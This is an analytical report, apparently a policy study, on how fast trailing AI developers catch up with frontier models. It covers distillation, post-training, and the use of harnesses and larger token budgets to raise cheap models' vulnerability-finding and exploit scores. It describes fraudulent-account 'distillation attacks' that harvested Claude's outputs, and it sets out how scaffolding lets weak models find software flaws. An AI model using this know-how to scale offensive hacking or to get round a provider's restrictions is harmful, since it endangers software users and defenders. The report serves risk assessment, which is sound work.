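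The match between MIRI's highest rate and the observed lags is weaker support than it looks, because both depend heavily on public benchmarks. Tuning models to those benchmarks makes the lag look too short, and would also make the computation needed for a given capability seem to fall too fast. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since CAISI's partly private tests still gave lags of six to eight months.

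### Savings that need scale

Followers benefit from falling costs only if they can use the improvements that cause them, and many of these are improvements in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment comparing the model designs and training data of 2019 with those of recent years. The newer data came from a much larger part of the web, and a classifier had picked out the most useful text. Data made more difference than design, although the article cautions against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument but points to signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, for example by making reinforcement learning work on language models.

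Anyone can download the best public datasets. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A follower has to pay for its own data and environments or find cheaper substitutes, and the formula includes neither cost.

Other savings may appear only in very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find out which inventions had saved the most computation. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and also removed later refinements to the Transformer. Most refinements cut the computation needed by less than half, and their effect did not grow with scale. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased, from needing about 8 times less computation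 at a modest level of performance to 29 times less at a higher one.

By projecting their results to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for the same capability 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which help more in larger runs. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, the reduction over the same period was only about 20-fold. The researchers conclude that developers with more computation have gained more from better algorithms.

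The measured rate of improvement depends on the starting point. Compared with the LSTM, a series of increasingly large modern Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series shows a single twofold gain in efficiency and no annual improvement. The second comparison is closer to the situation of a follower today, which is trying to catch up with leaders who already use Transformers. If there really were no annual improvement (*r* = 1), a follower could catch up only by getting more computation.

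*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when a developer has enough training computation to use them. The access effect then disappears, and the catch-up time becomes ln *k* / ln *g*. With a tenfold disadvantage, a follower that increases its computation fivefold a year needs 17 months to catch up. A follower with a flat budget, whose computation grows only because chips get cheaper, needs more than six years.

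The actual situation is probably less extreme. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the projection to 2023 budgets extends the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test different data, post-training, or anything invented after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for savings that grow with scale and found the effect negligible, although it relied on a statistical model fitted to published results rather than on controlled experiments. DeepSeek also came close to OpenAI's o1 within months using less training computation, so while scale seems to matter, followers have clearly found other ways to reduce the computation they need.

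### What would make the lag widen

Leaders' rising spending makes their next models harder for followers to match, but it doesn't delay followers in reaching a level that a frontier model has already reached. If the leaders' training computation grows by a factor *h* each year and the followers' by *g*, the leaders' advantage *k* grows by *h*/*g*, and the lag lengthens by ln(*h*/*g*)/ln(*r g*) years each year. Suppose *r* is 6, the followers' computation doubles each year, and the leaders' grows fourfold, which is close to the historical average for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The lag then grows by a little over three months a year.

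Spending on training has risen steeply in the past. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The recent trend is less clear. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls reports that companies were no longer gaining enough from ever larger pre-training runs, but argues that the race to scale them up isn't over. Epoch AI's article says that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. That slow growth may be one reason followers have kept up. A new round of much larger training runs could leave them further behind, particularly if the biggest gains need scale.

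Limits on chips directly slow the growth of followers' computation. At *r* = 3 and with a tenfold disadvantage, a follower whose computation stopped growing, instead of growing fivefold a year, would need 25 months to catch up rather than 10. If its computation halved every year, it would need more than five years. If *r* times *g* fell to 1 or below, it would never catch up. The projection that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind as they lose access to rented American chips is based on a much smaller slowdown than any of these.

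Secrecy also lengthens the lag. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent rediscovery. If a leader's private methods make its computation three times as effective, a tenfold advantage in computation becomes, in effect, thirtyfold. At *r* = 16, that adds almost five months to the lag.

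Rediscovering a method also takes computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. A trailing developer short of chips would therefore find it harder both to use such methods and to discover them independently.

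## What followers gain from distillation and post-training

Distillation lets a follower short of chips save computation by training on a stronger model's answers. The follower can also keep an existing model and spend its computation on post-training, usually by having the model practise tasks and rewarding success. Restricting a frontier model could block some distillation, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use, but it does much less to hinder post-training. How much a restriction slows followers therefore depends partly on which method has done more to bring them close to the frontier.

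### How distillation works

The term once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, traces it to a 2015 paper in which one model, the student, learns to match the full probability distribution of another, the teacher. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the student gives it *q*(*y*), training reduces

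*L* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*),

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider who queries a closed model usually sees only the finished text. Each token in that text is a single draw from the teacher's distribution. Training on it reduces −log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability the student gives to the token that appeared. Averaged over many draws, this loss equals the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and the student's, so the student moves towards the same target as it would if trained on the full distribution, but needs more examples. Most distillation by outsiders today uses such text.

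Followers can collect reasoning, grades and practice tasks from a frontier model, as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports requests for its model Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step and to grade answers against criteria. Other requests aimed to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. A follower can train its own model, the student, to imitate the answers and reasoning, and use the grades and tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts.

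The clearest published example of what transfers comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its own DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets out the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
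| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two tests. The smallest student did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. Even a small model seems to learn answer formats and step-by-step methods for familiar problems easily, while hard problems and specialist knowledge seem to need a larger one. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are similarly weak at tasks that depend on recalling many facts. Long tasks with tools are also hard to teach by example alone, because a model has to learn to recover from its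 own mistakes and the teacher's text mostly records the teacher's mistakes.

### The scale of copying and its effect

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not name Z.ai. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert:

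| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says they targeted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion |

The R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough data to matter, but DeepSeek seems to have collected too little to explain much of its progress, unless the grading was unusually valuable. Anthropic did not list cyberattack skills among the targets.

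Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from account data and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It also argues that these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't measure how much any of them improved, and requests alone can't show that. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, says one problem with such accusations is that it's hard to tell from a customer's traffic whether they intend to use it for training.

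Some researchers look for copying by comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this method, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

The evidence on how much computation distillation saves is also patchy. Without distillation, matching the GPQA scores of models distilled from R1 would take several times more pre-training computation, and matching their MATH scores would take orders of magnitude more, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across a range of tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than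 GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The article tentatively estimates from such cases that distillation can cut the computation needed severalfold, though not tenfold. It expects much bigger savings for a developer that wants only a narrow set of skills, which is a concern because capability thresholds cover narrow skills.

If distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor *d*, the catch-up formula gives a time of ln(*k*/*d*)/ln(*r g*). At Ho and colleagues' rate, which excludes distilled models, a follower with a flat budget and a tenth of the leader's computation needs 15 months to catch up. Cutting the computation needed threefold reduces that to eight months, and cutting it fivefold reduces it to five. These figures are close to the observed lags, but distillation is only one possible explanation for them.

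Nobody has measured well how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. Followers rarely disclose where their training data came from, and the companies that accuse them see only the requests sent to their models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect has been oversold. According to the paper, a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and losing them wouldn't slow Chinese developers very much.

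A follower can also learn from a developer other than the leader. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, Inkling, and then began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their outputs. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

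### How post-training adds skills

With reinforcement learning, a model can get better at things no teacher has shown it. The model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, called an environment, and a grader scores the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

Learning from practice only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts, that chance is about 10% for a model with a success rate of 0.1% and over 99% for one with a success rate of 5%. If the task gives no credit for partial progress, the weaker model has almost nothing to learn from. A modest amount of distillation can therefore have a large effect early on, by raising the success rate enough for the model to learn from practice. This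 also makes it hard to tell afterwards how much each method contributed.

A follower that relies on practice needs environments, graders and enough computation to run many attempts. None of these requires access to a restricted model. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes part of Z.ai's training system. The system uses separate processors to generate attempts and to update the model, so updates don't have to wait for the slowest attempt to finish, which matters more as tasks get longer.

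### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The company says it kept the same base model and that every gain came from more post-training. Z.ai has a small budget by American standards. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

The new training used more environments, and they were more like real engineering work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one in which the model had to find out why a machine learning system was training slowly, speed it up and prove that the results hadn't suffered. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them and also designed the rewards for some tasks. The company checked graders by testing whether they accepted a correct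 solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* reports these scores, all of them the developer's own figures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploits for known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploit tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws in open-source software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
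| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The ExploitBench score rose by 30 points to 54.4%, closing more than half of the gap to the 76.5% that the card gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark gives credit for 16 stages of progress, so this score does not mean that GLM-5.3 fully exploited half the flaws. A technology company's blog post, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), points out that a model can sometimes earn this credit through a flaw other than the intended one.

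Part of the increase may also come from a change in the software used to run the test. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 itself, inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It reports no new run of GLM-5.2 in its notes on ExploitBench, and the 24.4% it gives for that model is identical to the score that British and American government institutes had published. If Z.ai reused that score, the two models were tested with different software.

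Some outside evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 really did improve in general ability. On the index that Artificial Analysis used at the time, it scored seven points higher than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, where GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Epoch AI's later cyber index put GLM-5.3 ahead of every other open-weight model.

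Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, although the company calls the cyber skills "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai was surprised that the model's ability to build exploits improved so much more than it had intended. The scores fit that account, since the model's score on CyberGym, which is closer to what the company trained for, rose by only seven points. But the model had less room to improve on CyberGym, so the smaller gain there is weaker evidence than it looks.

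Whether the skill was wholly unplanned matters little to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. The ability to read, debug and change complicated code helps with both engineering and exploitation, so a company that wants a better programming model may end up with a more dangerous one. This may take weeks, much less time than training a new base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already public under a permissive licence when GLM-5.3 appeared, so another organisation with suitable training environments and enough computation could have attempted the same thing. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have given little warning of the result.

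Other developers have also improved existing models in this way. Noze notes that DeepSeek kept the architecture of V4 Flash and changed the post-training. OpenRouter's *AI Models That Allow Distillation and Training* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained successor to Kimi K3.

### Whether GLM-5.3 relied on copying

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert rejects distillation as the main explanation for the new model, arguing that a developer can't simply distil environments, the infrastructure to run them or the methods for combining them. He thinks the largest factor is that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He also thinks GLM-5.3 is narrower than its rivals, and its weaker results on general knowledge support this. American data companies have begun selling to Chinese developers, who may be buying some of the same environments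 that American developers use, though Lambert is unsure how large this trade is.

Even if he is right, distillation may still contribute substantially. A strong model can write practice tasks and grade attempts at them, and Anthropic says its rivals were collecting such tasks and grades, among other things. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell whether a closed American model helped to build its training environments or rewards.

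The base model may not have been developed independently either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If they were right, GLM-5.3 would still show how much post-training can add to an existing model, but it would be weaker evidence of how far a developer could get without ever copying other models.

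### Whether restricting a model stops copying

Restricting a model's release plausibly also protects against copying. A follower can't train on Mythos Preview's exploits if it never sees them, and Anthropic's public models block advanced offensive requests. Followers also seem to value outputs from the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

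Kimi K3 looks like an example of this protection. It came within about four months of the frontier on general ability, but in the government institutes' test it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain plenty of programming and very little exploitation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3, so any copying from it would have happened late in K3's training.

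But K3's score would be the same if Moonshot had copied nothing and had just given its model little practice at building exploits. GLM-5.2 scored even lower, and Z.ai more than doubled that score in two months with GLM-5.3. Unless Z.ai had a hidden source of frontier exploits, a weak result like K3's reflects what a developer has trained for so far, and further post-training can change it. GLM-5.3 came about four weeks after K3 and cast doubt on the idea that K3's weakness showed restrictions were working.

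GLM-5.3 remained 22 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, and Z.ai acknowledged that it is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation. Restricting release may do more to slow followers at these later stages, where good examples are scarce and a weak model rarely earns a reward in training. It could also be that the later stages are harder and Z.ai hasn't reached them yet.

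The measured lags don't show whether restricting access to models slows copying. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July that GLM-5.2 trailed the cyber frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. The shorter lag doesn't show that restrictions have failed, because GLM-5.2 had drawn level with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and which anyone could pay to use. Comparing lags across subjects is also inconclusive, because the cyber lag Epoch AI measured is longer than its published general average but about the same as that average under the stricter rule for ties.

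On the formula's assumptions, losing a threefold saving from distillation would lengthen the lag from eight months to 15. That is close to the most a restriction could add, because it assumes the follower loses access to every teacher model. A follower could still query the best unrestricted model or download an open one, and the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricted access to models such as Mythos will be a temporary setback for some developers, and more serious for independent companies than for large technology groups with their own data. Slowing the independent companies would still help defenders, because companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

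Restricting a model also can't hide that its capabilities are possible. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90%, but Epoch AI's article cites it as evidence that news of a breakthrough encourages others to reproduce it. Once Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, every other developer had reason to think that training for exploitation was likely to work.

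A developer could separate the explanations most directly by training two copies of one base model in the same environments and adding a frontier model's outputs to the training data of only one. If both copies improved equally at exploitation, copying the frontier model would matter little for that skill. Z.ai or Moonshot could do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result. An outside evaluator can at least run GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in identical software to see how much of the 30-point gain is real.

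A follower's other weaknesses would also help show why it is poor at exploitation. If K3 is poor at it because Claude wouldn't answer questions about it, K3 should also do unusually badly on the biological questions that Claude blocks, and normally on related questions that Claude answers. If Moonshot had merely neglected cyber training, there would be no reason to expect the same gap in biology. Anthropic could also publish how often the accounts it traced to Moonshot asked for exploits and how many of those requests Claude refused.

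## What tools and extra computing time add to a weaker model

People can also make a model perform better without training it further. Its performance depends on the harness (the software that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its results), the number of attempts it gets, and its token budget, which limits how much text it can process on a task. A test score therefore describes a model under particular settings. Someone who gives a trailing model more computing time on each task may reach a given ability sooner than the measured lags suggest.

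Published cyber scores differ in how many attempts they allow a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the tests behind its cyber index. For most, the score is the average success rate of a single attempt. But OpenAI counts a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and it allows 16 attempts on its simulated networks. Anthropic allows eight on a test of blockchain programs. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would score about 34% with eight attempts, 46% with 12 and 56% with 16.

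### Repeated attempts

Those figures come from the same formula as for practice in reinforcement learning, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which assumes that the attempts are independent. For a 5% success rate and 20 attempts, it gives

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, but that only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked. Picking one of the 20 answers at random still gives a 5% chance of being right. Even a check that accepts every right answer and just 10% of the wrong ones may not be enough, because only about a third of the answers it accepts will be right.

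Many software flaws are easy to check. A test program can run the software on an input that a model proposes and detect whether the input corrupts memory, usually within seconds and at almost no cost. Flaws in the rules about who can see or do what are harder to check, because the software runs normally and checking them requires knowing what the rules should have been.

Laboratory protocols are even harder to check. Someone has to carry them out, which can take days or weeks and uses up materials. A good protocol may also fail because of a mistake at the bench, so a novice with 20 plausible protocols could struggle to tell whether a failure was due to the protocol or their own technique.

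Real attempts also aren't independent. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models four times each on 95 real flaws in open-source software. On average, one pass found roughly 36% of the flaws and four passes found 53%. If each pass had an independent 36% chance of finding each flaw, four passes would have found about 83%. Some flaws were beyond a given model however often it tried, and a model that missed a flaw once was more likely to miss it again.

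Different models miss different flaws, so running several models works better than running one repeatedly. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128.

### Larger token budgets

A user can let the model work for longer instead of starting again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the British institute ran with Irregular. AISI allowed an unusually large budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a way to condense their earlier work so they could keep track of it. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

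Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern for seven models attacking simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI also reports cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, the cost per success is $200. As the budget per run grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises, because extending a run wastes money once the model has made a fatal mistake.

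The largest published effect comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. It used 291 cyber tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. Lyptus found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress, longer than the 5.7-month lag of open models behind closed ones in the same study.

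Part of that gain may come from a second attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short web summary of the study, indicates that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model might have solved some of them on a second try with the original budget.

It would also be wrong to subtract ten months from a trailing model's lag, because GPT-5.3-Codex was one of the best models of its time and AISI found that older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones. Many earlier models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens helped them little. This changed with models released in November 2025. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had reached the level of one of those models, Gemini 3 Pro, on Epoch AI's general index. The best open-weight models may therefore now be able to use long budgets too, although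 a general score can't establish that.

Larger budgets also raise frontier models' scores, so they need not narrow the gap between models. But a trailing model that needs a $60 budget to cross a capability threshold has still crossed it. AISI warns that the effect may not hold outside cybersecurity, and notes that other researchers' results suggest it doesn't hold for some software engineering tasks.

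### What AISLE and Vidoc tested

The claim that small open models matched Mythos Preview comes mainly from AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He tested eight cheaper models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its model. He gave each one the single function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which of its data came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. Each model answered one request, with no tools and no way to run code.

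All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust, although it had done well on FreeBSD.

Fort did not ask the models to search either operating system for the flawed function, and some of his prompts hinted at the kind of error to consider. When asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, the models gave plausible outlines, but nobody ran them, whereas Mythos Preview had built a working exploit. Fort says his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The results show that small models could recognise a flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but not that they could match Mythos Preview.

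A week later, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* described a test closer to real use. Vidoc, which also sells security software, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both are strong commercial models, so the test provides little evidence about small ones. Vidoc told each model which file to examine, and the model planned how to divide it into pieces. A separate copy of the model then reviewed each piece and could read the rest of the project's code.

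Vidoc tested both models on five cases, with three runs per model. Both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc did not try to build exploits or test whether the models would report flaws in sound code.

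### From one function to a whole codebase

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part himself. In a forum discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared his test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the task somewhat harder by giving three models whole files. The models could read and search the code but received no description of the flaw. Three flaws from this study also appear in at least one of the other two tests:

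| Flaw | Fort: the function alone | Vidoc Security: a file split into pieces | David and Gervais: whole files |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 8 of 8 models | GPT-5.4 3/3, Opus 4.6 3/3 | GPT-5.5 3/3, Claude 1/3, Kimi K2 0/3 |
| OpenBSD | 1 of 8 in full | GPT-5.4 0/3, Opus 4.6 3/3 | 0/3 for all three models |
| FFmpeg (H.264 video) | Not tested | Partial for both models | 0/3 for all three models |

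The open-weight Kimi K2 recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort showed it the function, but missed it in all three attempts when it had to look through some 2,900 lines. Across all six flaws in the study, Kimi K2 proposed more candidates than either of the other models, and none was the right one. This supports the objection, although the two tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of Kimi K2. (The paper calls its Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists appears to belong to the much older Opus 4.)

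Kimi K2's 18 attempts cost $3.50, while GPT-5.5's cost $61. For $61, Kimi K2 could have made about 17 times as many attempts. David and Gervais note that three attempts per flaw are too few to detect a small chance of success, so many more attempts might have helped.

AISLE replies that the harness can single out the code. Software can split a codebase into functions and show them to a cheap model one at a time, so the model never has to search. In *System Over Model*, Fort reported that a simple scanner of this kind, run over the entire FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, let cheap models find real flaws without hand-picked code. The security blogger clearbluejar says in *System Over Model, Tested* that Fort's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw with GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, for under $100. When clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both seemed to miss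 the flaw at first, but a re-run changed that result.

Other work supports splitting up the code. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication in which both open and frontier models did better with single functions than with whole files, and an open model matched a frontier model on single functions. Scanning every function solves the search problem, but it means asking the model about a huge amount of code that has nothing wrong with it.

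### False alarms on sound code

Two days after Fort's first post, a reader pointed out that one of his small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after developers had fixed it. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a scanner with that error rate would raise 666 false alarms for each real finding. The true error rate is probably lower, because a newly fixed function closely resembles a flawed one and Fort thinks his prompts encouraged the models to find something. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false alarms for every real flaw, and three correct runs aren't enough to show that GPT-OSS-120b is that reliable.

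Larger models also raise false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that frontier models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound code samples, compared with 9.7% for a specialised model that the paper's authors appear to have built.

*HoF-Bench* gives a more favourable picture of how well a harness can reduce false alarms. Its harness has a model review each finding several times before a person sees it. Simecek and colleagues report that only three or four distinct findings remained for each known flaw that a model rediscovered. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash rediscovered 62 of the 95 flaws in four passes, close to the best result of 65. But the models received the files that contained the flaws, so the test can't measure how often they would raise alarms about sound files. AISLE built the benchmark from flaws that its own AI systems had found. The median model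 found 31% of the flaws in C, the language of much core internet software, compared with 81% in JavaScript.

De Wachter and colleagues used a far weaker model, with only about 4 billion parameters. Given one flawed function and one sound one, it scored the flawed one higher 73% of the time. When the sound function was the fixed version of the flawed one, this fell to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The team therefore used conventional software to pick out suspicious functions in more than 4,000 projects, and used the model only to rank them so that reviewers could start with the most promising. The search ran on three desktop machines and led to 187 confirmed memory flaws.

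Other parts of the system contributed most to those findings. Stronger AI agents and human reviewers checked the candidates the model ranked. In a separate test on 75 publicly known flaws, the model ranked the right function among a project's top 25 candidates in 21% of cases, only 1.4 times as often as a random order did. The campaign shows that a very weak model can help with one step, but not that weak models can do the whole job.

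The cost of checking candidate flaws can also cancel out the savings from a cheap model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for comparing the total cost of the process at a fixed quality. If checking a candidate costs $100, each real flaw costs $400 in checking when one in four candidates is real and $5,000 when one in 50 is, regardless of the model's price.

Earlier models were already good at spotting flaws, but Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding them may be in confirming that they are real, because it can often build a working exploit. Even so, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that security companies got the best results from such models when experienced researchers checked the findings.

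In one respect, false alarms hinder attackers less than defenders, because attackers can stop at the first flaw they can exploit, while defenders want to find every serious flaw and have to deal with every report.

### When a harness closes the gap

A harness can make up for a weaker model if the task divides into steps within the model's reach and something can check the result of each step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checks, it completes the whole task in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If the harness checks every step and allows up to three tries, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole task about 92% of the time.

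One hard step can undo most of this gain. If the model succeeds at one of the ten steps only 1% of the time, its chance of completing the task with three tries per step falls to about 3%. If attempts are easy to check, the user could allow more tries, and 69 tries would give the model about a 50% chance of passing that step. More tries won't help if the model can't do the step at all.

Tools and extra computing time are well suited to finding memory flaws, because software can divide the code and test the results. They are less suited to a long attack on a company's network. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex did well at individual techniques but was unreliable at putting them in order and adapting when something went wrong. A harness could supply some of that planning, but failed attempts may alert the people defending the network, so the attacker can't count on being able to try again.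 In laboratory work, a harness can split up the planning and reading, but someone still has to do each experiment to learn whether it worked.

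## Cyber skills: from the restricted Mythos Preview to downloadable models

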